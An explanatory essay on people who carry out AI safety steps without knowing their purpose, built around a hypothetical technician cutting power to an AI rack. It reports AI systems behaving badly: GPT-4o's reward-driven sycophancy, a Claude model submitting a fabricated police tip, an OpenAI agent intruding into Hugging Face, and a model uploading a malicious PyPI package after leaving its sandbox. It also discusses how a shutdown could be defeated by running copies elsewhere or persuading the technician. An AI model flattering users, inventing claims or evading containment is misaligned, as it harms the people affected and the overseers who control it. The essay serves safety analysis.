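# Unwitting Human Links in AI Safety and When They Fail

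## What is an unwitting human link?

An unwitting human link, or unwitting link, is a person whose action other people rely on as a safety measure, but who has not been told what the action is for. The idea matters in AI safety because a plan for stopping a dangerous AI system may end with a physical act, such as cutting the power. The person standing next to the equipment may be a contractor or shift worker who knows nothing about the system running on it. Hardly anyone has studied unwitting links in AI directly. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear plants, chemical works and hospitals, and only some of it applies to AI.

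A hypothetical technician works nights in a data centre, where computers are stacked in metal cabinets called racks. If the red lamp on one rack's door comes on, the technician has standing instructions to switch off that rack's power at the breaker and pull out its network cables. The technician believes the lamp signals a cooling fault. In fact, the rack runs an AI system, and the lamp comes on when the people responsible for the system have decided to shut it down. By then, software has stopped everything it can, but the shutdown isn't complete until the technician disconnects the rack.

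The cooling fault is a cover story, meaning a false or partial reason given to a worker in place of the real one. It is easy to believe because some computer rooms work roughly this way. LSST's *Computer Room Shutdown and Recovery*, a procedure from an astronomical survey project, lists a first tier of machines that IT staff may power off in an emergency without authorisation or help from the systems' owners. A technician used to rules like that would see nothing odd in the lamp.

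### Four things a worker may or may not know

"Knowing what a task is for" runs together several things that can come apart:

1. The action itself: what to do, and on what signal.
2. That the action is a safety step and not ordinary upkeep.
3. The hazard that the step guards against.
4. What follows if nobody carries it out.

The technician knows exactly what the action is but is mostly wrong about everything else. Isolating the rack looks like a protective step to the technician, who thinks it protects the hardware from heat and that skipping it would ruin some servers.

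A supervisor could also tell the technician "this is a safety step, never skip it" and decline to explain further, or say that people may get hurt if the rack stays on, without saying how. Workers told these different things might behave quite differently, but all of them are unwitting links because none of them knows what the hazard is. Someone who knows that the rack runs an AI system which may need stopping is no longer an unwitting link, even if they have only a vague idea of how bad a failure would be.

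A false belief also has effects that having no belief does not. Suppose the lamp comes on and the technician touches the rack and finds it cool. Given the cover story, that is decent evidence that the lamp is broken, and a conscientious technician might log a faulty sensor and move on. Without the story, a cool rack would mean nothing in particular to the technician.

This affects which mistakes to expect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary of risk terms divides human failures into two classes. An error of omission is a failure to perform a required action. An error of commission is performing the action incorrectly, or doing something that wasn't required and that helps a system to fail. If the technician ignores the lamp, that is an error of omission. The rack stays on, and someone upstream may notice that it is still drawing power. The technician would make an error of commission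 by first asking the operations desk to move the rack's jobs to the rack next door, to spare the customers an outage, and then isolating the first rack exactly as instructed. This would be good work if the problem were a cooling fault. For the real purpose it is far worse than doing nothing, because it gives the AI system a new place to run while everyone is watching the rack that was shut off.

### Barriers in series and in parallel

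In safety engineering, a barrier is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, defines a barrier as any means, physical or not, "planned" to prevent or control an unwanted event or accident or to reduce its effects, and lists human barriers alongside physical and technical ones. The word "planned" leaves room for the unwitting link, because someone must plan the barrier, but Sklet's wording does not require the person who carries it out to be the planner.

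A barrier usually has several parts. *Safety-Barrier Diagrams for Documenting Safety of Hydrogen Applications* (Duijm and Markert, 2007) describes it as a series of elements, each a technical system or a human action. An active barrier, one that responds to an event, always involves detection, diagnosis and action. In the paper's example, which is a barrier against overfilling a tank, an instrument registers the level, an alarm sounds, an operator presses a button, and a powered valve closes. The alarm alone does not stop the tank from overfilling. In the data centre, the corresponding elements are the lamp and its wiring, the technician, and the breaker and cables.

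Elements arranged like this are in series, so the barrier works only if every one of them works. If they fail independently with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the barrier works with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$. Say each of three elements fails once in a hundred times. The barrier then fails about three times in a hundred, which is worse than any of its parts. (These figures are only for the arithmetic; estimating how often a real technician would fail is the business of human reliability analysis, a family of methods for the purpose.)

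In parallel protection, by contrast, any one of several complete barriers is enough to prevent the accident. The NRC gives the example of a parachutist with a main and a reserve chute, who dies only if both fail. Two independent barriers that each fail three times in a hundred will both fail about nine times in ten thousand. Such barriers are parallel for reliability purposes because only one has to work, even though diagrams often show them one behind the other along the path to the accident, which makes them look like a series.

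As described, the technician is in series, because the shutdown needs the rack isolated and nobody else will isolate it. If the designers added a breaker that trips automatically, the technician would become a backup, though perhaps a poorer one than the diagram suggests. Duijm and Markert point out that many barriers depend on the same power supply, control system or single operator, so one can no longer simply multiply the probabilities. If one signal both lights the lamp and trips the breaker, losing that signal defeats both barriers. Posting a second technician to watch the same lamp has the same weakness.

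The definitions so far do not specify whether the human element has to understand the barrier. Duijm and Markert place training and clear procedures outside the barrier, as supports that cannot stop an accident themselves but matter a good deal to whether the barrier works. INERIS's *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), a guide from the French institute for industrial risks, requires a human barrier to pass some minimum tests before an analyst may count it. One test is that the organisation has identified and supplied what the operator needs to know, including awareness of the safety issues behind the task. INERIS includes this because people do not apply safety rules mechanically, but interpret them in the light of experience and circumstances, sometimes to good effect and sometimes not. The technician's barrier would have trouble passing this test.

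A similar expectation appears even for a very simple task, which is relevant because the guide covers hazardous industrial plants, where most work is arguably much more complex than isolating a rack. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017), which summarises advice from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, gives the example of a crane driver who hears an overload alarm. The driver should have no decision to make about whether to stop the lift, and should stop the crane within three seconds. But the driver is still expected to understand correctly what the alarm means, and to do so within one second. The technician's instruction removes the understanding as well as the decision.

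### Why the technician is not an overseer

When companies and regulators speak of human oversight of AI, they mean oversight by an informed overseer rather than an unwitting link. An informed overseer is someone who knows that an organisation has assigned them to watch an AI system and who can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

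The important word here is "deliberate". Oversight, Gaube and colleagues write, "does not arise incidentally". An organisation has to designate particular people, train them for the role and give them a place in its structure. The technician has been trained to isolate racks but has not been designated to oversee anything.

The same definition allows oversight to be distributed, possibly across several organisations. For example, an operator may check single outputs while a compliance officer watches how information moves between departments. But carrying out a shutdown that someone else ordered doesn't give the technician a share of the oversight on Gaube and colleagues' terms, because they also want tasks to have clear goals and responsibilities to be explicitly allocated to each party, and the technician was given a false goal. They do treat overseer and user as roles that one person can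 combine, so the company could make the technician an overseer, but it would have to tell them first.

The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), ties oversight to the explicit aim of mitigating risk. Under this framework, not everyone near an AI system counts as oversight personnel; a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot, for instance, is a user.

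A person's place in the causal chain does not settle the matter either. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains the usual distinction between a human in the loop, whom a process needs to produce any output, and a human on the loop, who stands outside the normal chain and can prevent, change or override its output. The technician partly fits both descriptions. The AI system does its everyday work without them and they can halt it, like a human on the loop, but the shutdown cannot finish without them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, hold that an overseer must be on the loop, systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously. By their account, someone who has to click "approve" on every decision and does so without real judgement is not an overseer. That person could start paying attention, but the technician cannot, because they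 have never heard of the thing they would need to attend to.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person is effective in overseeing a system if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. The technician has considerable causal power, because cutting the power and network stops whatever is running on the rack. But if a copy of the AI system is already running elsewhere, the breaker is a pseudo-option, and the technician has no way to find out.

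Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of one's situation, in particular of the risk and of an action that would reduce it. Sterz and colleagues say that a person may be ignorant of some aspects of the situation so long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. The technician knows what to do and when, which may be enough.

A correct instruction may be enough on a night when everything goes to plan, but it can stand in for knowledge of the risk only while events match what its writers foresaw. If the rack is cool, the lamp flickers, or a manager calls to ask that the rack stay on until morning because an important job is running, the technician has to judge how much weight to give the lamp, and for that they need to know what it means. Sterz and colleagues expect an oversight person to understand the possible risks, the available interventions and the effects of each. The technician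 is wrong about the risk and about the main effect of the intervention, so this condition fails.

Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Night shifts and a lamp that almost never comes on are not ideal, but an ordinarily rested technician still meets this condition. This holds even if the technician is deceived, since Sterz and colleagues treat self-control as distinct from epistemic access, and a misinformed person can still act on a decision.

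The last condition, fitting intentions, requires that the person wants to mitigate the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Even a well-meaning technician cannot want this, because nobody can intend to contain a danger they do not know exists. The technician intends to protect some servers, or just to follow the instruction. This usually leads to the same action as knowing about the danger would, but it can lead to a different one when isolating the rack would upset a customer. A technician who believes the only risk is a possible cooling fault might reasonably wait twenty minutes to avoid that.

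The technician has causal power and, on most nights, self-control, but lacks epistemic access and cannot form the intention the role needs. By these definitions, the technician is a component of a safety system and does not exercise oversight. That does not make the technician a bad component, since factories are right to install stop buttons, which also lack epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on context, so their test cannot establish how often the rack would be isolated.

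What does follow is that a company cannot count the technician as the human overseeing its AI system. The oversight lies with whoever decides that the lamp should come on, and if a program makes that decision, there may be no human oversight at that point at all. Responsibility moves the same way. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so the technician answers for carrying out an instruction about a rack and does not answer for containing an AI system. (Legal duties of oversight are a separate matter.)

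A component also needs someone to look after it. McLeod and Randle want every barrier to have an identified owner with enough standing in the organisation to keep it in working order. The owner is rarely the person who performs the barrier. An unwitting link depends on its owner more than other barriers do. The crane driver in their example is expected not to begin a lift if the overload alarm is out of action. But a technician who notices that the lamp has been dead for a month, on a rack that has never run hot, has little reason to treat it as urgent.

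## Who already plays this part around AI systems?

The night technician is hypothetical, but real people already stand between AI systems and harm without knowing it. Some label or rate the material a model learns from. Others work at organisations that happen to be in the way of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance on the web. Guards, electricians and network engineers probably belong here too, though the evidence for them is thin. Few of these people are unwitting links in the full sense, which requires somebody to rely on them for safety, and in several of the cases below nobody had planned to rely on them.

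### People whose judgements shape a model

AI developers pay large numbers of people to label examples and compare a model's answers. Some of this work is a safety measure. To build a filter for violent text, a developer needs people to mark which passages are violent, and the filter will tend to repeat their mistakes.

The people doing the marking, called annotators, may not know any of this. Josh Dzieza interviewed annotators in several countries for a 2023 investigation in *New York* magazine and The Verge. Their projects had meaningless code names. Many in Kenya knew their platform only as Remotasks and did not know that it belonged to the American company Scale AI. The platforms warned annotators not to discuss their work, but the work came in such small pieces that they had little to give away. The most likely motive for the secrecy is commercial, since a client's requests for data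 reveal what it is building.

Some data work is less secretive. The contractors Varsha Bansal interviewed for the Guardian in 2025 knew they were rating answers from Google's Gemini, although one had taken a job as a "writing analyst" expecting to write. Secrecy probably varies a good deal between clients, and a worker may know the client but not what a particular batch of labels is for.

That second kind of ignorance matters more for safety. An annotator might reasonably pass a joke about hitting a colleague if the labels are for a customer-service bot, but flag it if they are for a threat detector. An annotator who thinks the labels hardly matter may even give the task to a chatbot. But it is hard to trace a fault in a finished model back to labels like these. A better-documented case involves ordinary users.

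In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The result depends on which signals the developer includes and how it weights them.

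The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so their ratings probably made the model even more agreeable.

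A safeguard can lose its effect like this without anyone altering it. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal $1-w$, the frank answer's combined score is $1-0.8w$ and the flattering one's is $0.6+0.3w$. The flattering answer wins once $w$ exceeds about 0.36, even though the primary signal still scores the frank one higher.

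OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and data freshness, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one likely cause among several.

Users who press the thumbs-up button know they are rating an answer, but not that the rating will compete with the signal that limits flattery. They also see one conversation at a time, and a reassuring answer that seems harmless on its own may be part of a bad pattern over a month. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

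Users also played a second part in the episode, before the launch. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of them in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs ratings and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now says was wrong.

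Training on user feedback and then testing on users were two checks that shared a weakness in this case. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, the training makes the model more agreeable, and the users in the test then approve of the result. Human reliability analysts call this dependence, the degree to which one person's failure makes the next person's failure more likely.

It is only partly true that the informed people caught what the uninformed people missed. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Their unease may also have come from their experience as model designers rather than from knowing what the exercise was for. Users helped to catch the problem later. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed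 the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Among the remedies, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback before a release. Those users would know they were testing something, which people in an ordinary A/B test may not.

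### Outsiders who meet an AI agent's actions

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and invited the police to get in touch. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of a test. Anthropic disclosed the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

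Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never gone to investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on several news reports, dates Anthropic's own discovery to 28 September and its message to the police to 7 or 8 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip, and the police took more than 80 to learn what it was. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

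The spam mark kept a fabricated lead away from detectives, and this required no knowledge of AI. But neither Fortune nor Bot Mutiny reports whether a person or a filter applied the mark, so the case is weak evidence about human readers. A careful reader would have had reason to doubt the lead, because the model left the name and contact fields empty while asking for a reply, and the website contained no description of the perpetrator for anyone to match.

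Even so, a reader who noticed all this would most likely have taken the sender for a crank. That would have been enough to protect the murder inquiry, but Anthropic would not have learned that its model was submitting false information to the police, because people don't investigate where their spam comes from. The spam mark stopped one bad tip and also hid the evidence of a wider fault. More generally, people who stop something for an ordinary reason may prevent the immediate harm and still have no reason to alert anyone.

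Staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, understood much more of what they were seeing. On 16 July the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure. Staff had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. They correctly identified the intruder as an attacker and as an autonomous AI agent system. They did not know which model it ran on or that it came from OpenAI.

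The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that an agent was inside Hugging Face's system for about two and a half days. Hugging Face gives no exact time for the first alert, but it wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests it did so roughly four days or more after the attack began.

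Hugging Face's staff had help from a language model in first detecting the compromise. The model sorts security signals from the daily noise, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. Staff then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. They also changed their alerting so that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruder had moved through the company's systems over a weekend, so the old arrangement was probably slower when fewer people were at work, though the company does not say so outright.

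Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The responders switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machines. They were dealing with the consequences of OpenAI's failed containment, but they had no recognised standing that would have let them use the best tools.

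OpenAI took several more days to understand its own part in this. The programmer Simon Willison gives the order of events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After the disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI was investigating what it still thought was a separate incident. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. That was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

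So outside staff had contained the damage on their side before the developer knew that its agents had caused it. The human barrier worked, but this is a weak argument for keeping people uninformed. The responders were security professionals who knew what they were protecting and what sort of threat they faced, but not where the attack came from. If they had known that during the attack, they could have asked OpenAI to stop the agents directly.

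Another case from that summer involved PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download Python packages. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package there during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic notified all the affected parties. The notification does not show whether the repository's staff had already spotted the package or what they took it for, so the case cannot count for or against them as a barrier. An uploaded package would presumably look like the work of an ordinary criminal, and staff could remove it without guessing that a model had made it.

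The police wanted to keep junk out of their tip records, and Hugging Face wanted to protect its own systems. The AI developer had not planned to use any of these outsiders as unwitting links in its safety measures. A developer that planned to rely on such people would need to know that they would notice the right things and that it would hear what they found. In Philadelphia, information went only from the developer to the police.

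### Guards, electricians and network engineers

Support staff are the closest real counterpart to the technician with the red lamp, and the least documented. They probably play some part, because people look after the doors, power supplies and network connections of the buildings that house the computers running AI systems.

A guard who checks badges may be protecting a model from theft while thinking mainly about stolen laptops. An electrician may maintain the breaker that an emergency shutdown would use. If the electrician finds that breaker open, they might close it, because their job is normally to restore power. This problem isn't specific to AI, and an electrician who follows good practice would find out why a breaker is open before touching it. But the person they ask may not know the reason, or may not be willing to give it. These are plausible roles and errors, not reported incidents.

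There is firmer evidence that network settings act as a barrier around AI systems. In the Anthropic tests that led to the PyPI upload, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The Next Web reports that one outside partner had built all the evaluations concerned. So the containment depended on someone's configuration work, at least partly outside Anthropic. That person was not necessarily an unwitting link, because they may have known what the isolation was for and made a mistake.

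The role may also be growing. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic disclosed the October cases, it said it had already switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, and was moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment. Someone has to keep such connections closed through repairs, upgrades and requests for exceptions. An engineer who knows why the connection is closed would probably treat such a request differently from one who sees only an inconvenient network rule. Whether companies tell their engineers the reason is not public, but it is reasonable to assume that many do, since it is easy to explain.

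### Has a company hidden such a role on purpose?

No AI company is publicly known to have given someone a shutdown or monitoring role while hiding its purpose from them. The annotators who don't know their client are the closest case of deliberate concealment, but that secrecy seems to protect business plans, and many of their labels have nothing to do with safety. ChatGPT's users lacked an explanation of how their ratings mattered, but they weren't given a false one. The police and the Hugging Face responders had no assigned role in the developers' safety plans, so there was no role to conceal.

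The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that no such role exists. A company that had set one up would have an obvious reason to keep it secret, and the worker could hardly report a purpose they had never heard of. A technician given instructions about a red lamp would remember them, if at all, as a rule about cooling. But several people would have to know about a hidden shutdown role to design it, maintain it and decide when the lamp comes on, and any of them could talk. Deliberate versions therefore seem more likely to be rare or absent than common and perfectly secret.

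## Why would anyone keep a safety worker uninformed?

An AI company could have sensible reasons to hide a shutdown role from the person who performs it. A technician who has never heard of the AI system cannot reveal the plan to stop it, has no feelings about whether it should be stopped, and is a poor target for anyone trying to influence the shutdown by persuasion. The company also avoids some training and awkward conversations. Governments have long kept people uninformed to protect secrets, and medical researchers have done so to reduce bias, so we can check those two reasons against past cases.

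### Secrecy

People cannot leak what nobody told them. Secrecy matters for the red lamp because the shutdown plan is less useful once the AI system, or a person who wants to keep it running, knows how the plan ends. They could bribe the technician, cut the wire to the lamp, or have a copy of the system running elsewhere before the lamp comes on.

The historical model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes how the project's director, General Leslie Groves, compartmentalised knowledge. Workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss their work only with designated supervisors. Construction workers and low-level engineers generally wore red or blue badges. Senior scientists wore white ones, generally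 knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, and at Los Alamos could attend lectures on the project's progress. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

Compartmentalisation worked very well at keeping the atomic bomb secret from the general public. The news of Hiroshima came as a shock, and American newspapers filled with speculation about how their own country had made such a weapon. But the secrecy worked badly against Soviet intelligence. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Somebody has to understand a secret project, and compartmentalisation doesn't stop that person from talking. Nor did the leaks come only from the top scientists, since David Greenglass, who also spied for the Soviets, was a machinist.

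Groves did not rely on ignorance alone to keep workers silent, so it is hard to say how much ignorance contributed. The FBI checked every worker's background, military police guarded the checkpoints day and night, censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and all workers signed a pledge of silence.

The policy also caused problems. Scientists rebelled against it, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, won an exception for weekly colloquia, which he insisted they needed to solve difficult problems. Congressional leaders agreed to fund the project without legislative oversight. At Oak Ridge, the physicist Richard Feynman found that workers did not know how to handle the material safely because they did not know what it was.

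How much secrecy a company would gain depends on how many people it keeps uninformed. If each of $n$ informed people leaks independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one leak is $1-(1-q)^n$. Say $q$ is 1% and ten people designed the shutdown plan. The chance of a leak is then about 9.6%, and telling four shift technicians raises it only to about 13.1%. In a project with tens of thousands of workers, such as the Manhattan Project, telling everybody would make a leak nearly certain even if each worker were far more discreet. Comparing the company's plan to the Manhattan Project therefore overstates how much secrecy it would gain by keeping a handful of technicians uninformed.

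The technicians can still leak the instruction itself. "If the red lamp comes on, cut the power and pull the network cables" means little to most people, but anyone who knows what the rack runs could work out why the instruction exists.

### Freedom from bias

A person who knows what is at stake may see what they hope or expect to see. Medical researchers guard against this by blinding, which means keeping people unaware of which treatment each patient receives. In a drug trial it works roughly like this:

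1. Someone who will not treat or assess the patients generates a random sequence, which assigns each new patient to the drug or to a placebo.
2. The organisers hide the sequence from the staff who enrol patients, for example by using numbered, sealed, opaque containers. Otherwise a doctor who knew that the next patient would get the placebo might hold back someone very ill.
3. A manufacturer or pharmacist makes the drug and the placebo look identical and labels them with codes.
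4. The patients, the staff who treat them and the assessors who record the results all do their part without knowing who got what.
5. Somebody else keeps the key to the codes. Ideally an independent committee also reviews the results as they accumulate, in case the trial should stop early.

Step 2 is allocation concealment. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, distinguishes it from blinding. Concealment protects the allocation sequence until the patient has an assignment, and it is always possible. Blinding protects the sequence after that, but it is sometimes impossible because, for example, a surgeon knows which operation they are performing.

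Researchers have tried to measure how much difference blinding makes. They usually work with odds ratios. If the outcome is treatment failure, the odds ratio is the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a number below 1 means that the treatment seems to help. The effect of not blinding is then a ratio of two such ratios:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{\text{OR}_{\text{unblinded}}}{\text{OR}_{\text{blinded}}}$$

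An ROR below 1 means that the treatment looks better when people know who received it.

The cleanest way to measure observer bias is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials that had done so, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required some judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. Across all the trials together, the ROR was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval running from 0.43 up to 0.96, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratios by 36% on average. Suppose treatment fails in 50 of 100 controls, and blinded assessors count 44 failures among 100 treated patients. If unblinded assessors agreed on the controls but exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%, they would count about 33 failures among the treated patients.

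In the median trial, reclassifying about 3% of the patients would have removed the difference between blinded and unblinded assessments. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls, as one would expect if they hoped the new treatment worked.

Eight years later, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found almost no difference in estimated effects between trials with and without blinding. The study, known as MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same question, and made the comparison within each meta-analysis. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ROR was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised and recommended that researchers keep blinding until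 someone had replicated the result.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an exaggeration of 4% to 14% is roughly compatible with both. MetaBLIND also compared different trials, which may differ in ways other than blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest, for example, that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also show smaller benefits. That would hide some of the exaggeration. Comparing two assessments of the same patients mostly avoids this problem, but few trials do this, and they may not be typical.

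Later reviews suggest that the effect is real. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled within-trial comparisons and found an ROR of 0.86 for unblinded assessors. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, found an ROR of 0.69 for subjective outcomes and rated the evidence as high certainty. These reviews draw on much of the same research, so they should not count as independent confirmations. Blinding assessors seems likely to remove a real bias when the outcome requires judgement, but the size of that bias is quite uncertain.

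The technician, though, doesn't grade anything and so is more like a nurse who gives a patient a coded syringe than like an assessor. The evidence on blinding care providers is much weaker. Moustgaard and colleagues found an ROR of 1.01 for outcomes that depend on the providers' decisions, and Wang and colleagues call the effect uncertain.

Annotators are a better match, because someone comparing two answers could easily favour the one from their employer's new model. Hiding which is which is a sensible precaution, but the annotator can still know that the task is to compare models, and why it matters. Likewise, a blinded assessor normally knows that there is a trial, what it is testing and that the organisers are withholding the assignments. Blinding hides one fact from people who may understand everything else, whereas the cover story about cooling hides the purpose of the whole task. Evidence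 in favour of blinding therefore has very little bearing on the cover story.

### What trial staff did with the secret

Blinding and concealment also depend on people not trying to uncover the hidden fact, but people often try. Over eight years, Kenneth Schulz and a colleague ran more than 20 workshops for junior doctors, with 20 to 25 participants each, and asked whether anyone had deciphered a concealed assignment sequence or seen someone else do it. Schulz (1995), in *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, reports that participants usually stayed silent until he promised anonymity. More than half at every workshop then described at least one instance. Many had worked on several trials, so this does not mean that staff had subverted half of all trials.

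Most of the methods were simple. Staff read the sequence off a bulletin board, opened unsealed envelopes, held translucent ones up to a light bulb, or felt for differences in weight. Some took opaque envelopes to the "hot light", an intense lamp in the radiology department. One participant had given up on decoding a set of numbered containers when she found another doctor on the trial searching the principal investigator's files for the sequence. Impressed by his diligence, she helped him look.

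Schulz did not ask people why they did it, but some told him. Often they did not understand how their actions would affect the science. One wanted more practice at one kind of hysterectomy, and presumably steered patients toward that operation. Schulz suspects that some people were also motivated by curiosity, or by wanting a patient to get a treatment they already believed in.

His most relevant story for the technician is about a large pharmacy that was charging a trial $150 per participant to handle the random assignment. One weekend it ran out of one of the two drugs, so the pharmacists gave everybody the other one, "to avoid slowing enrollment". Nobody deciphered the assignments, and the substitution was helpful by a pharmacy's ordinary standards, but it ruined the randomisation for those patients. A technician who moves a rack's jobs to a neighbouring rack to spare the customers an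 outage makes the same kind of mistake.

Schulz recommends teaching staff why the procedures matter, which he thinks would prevent many of these problems. He puts even more emphasis on making the concealment hard to break, using foil or cardboard inside the envelopes and carbon paper to leave an audit trail. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes a trial whose staff also videotaped the sealed envelopes so that a second researcher could check them.

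A cover story has an advantage over an open secret because it gives people less reason to investigate. Schulz's doctors knew that someone was hiding something from them, and some treated it as a puzzle. The technician sees no puzzle as long as the cooling story holds up. But a red lamp on a cool rack would give them one, and they would try to solve it without knowing there was any reason not to.

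### Resistance to argument

In AI safety, the most distinctive argument for keeping workers uninformed is that people who don't know the stakes can't be persuaded to weigh them differently.

A technician may know that the rack runs an AI system and that the lamp means "shut it down". Before the breaker opens, the system or a person acting for it might send a message claiming that the shutdown order is a forgery, that a hospital depends on the system, or that the system is conscious and does not want to die. The technician may be unable to check any of this at three in the morning. Roughly, an informed person who feels free to decide will isolate the rack if $pH > C$, where $p$ is the chance that the system is dangerous, $H$ is the harm it would do and $C$ is the harm done by stopping it. A persuasive message can lower the person's estimate of $p$ or raise their estimate of $C$. A technician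 who simply follows "red lamp, open breaker" isn't making these estimates, so the message can't change the decision by altering them. If the technician thinks the rack has a cooling fault, a plea from it would, if anything, seem like a prank.

However, ignorance protects the technician only from arguments about the AI system. Under the cover story, the choice is between some overheated servers and some annoyed customers, so the stakes seem much lower. It takes no eloquence to write "The sensor on that rack is faulty, please leave it on until morning", and an uninformed technician has less reason to resist that message than an informed one.

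Most of the protection may come from the rule rather than the ignorance. A company could tell the technician what the lamp means, warn them that people may try to talk them out of isolating the rack, and require them to isolate it anyway. Whether a person would follow that rule under pressure is an empirical question. But to justify keeping the technician uninformed, the company would have to show that an uninformed technician does better than an informed one with this rule, not just better than an informed one without it.

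### Cost and calm

Training takes time, and contractors come and go. If a company wants to vet everyone who knows about the shutdown plan, informing the night shift also means a delay for each new hire. These are reasonable grounds for not giving every technician a course in AI safety, but weak grounds for withholding a two-sentence explanation. Keeping workers uninformed also takes work. Pitre and colleagues note that blinding takes significant resources and makes a trial more complicated to run. A company with a cover story has to keep it consistent with the manuals, the maintenance records and what the cooling engineers tell their coworkers.

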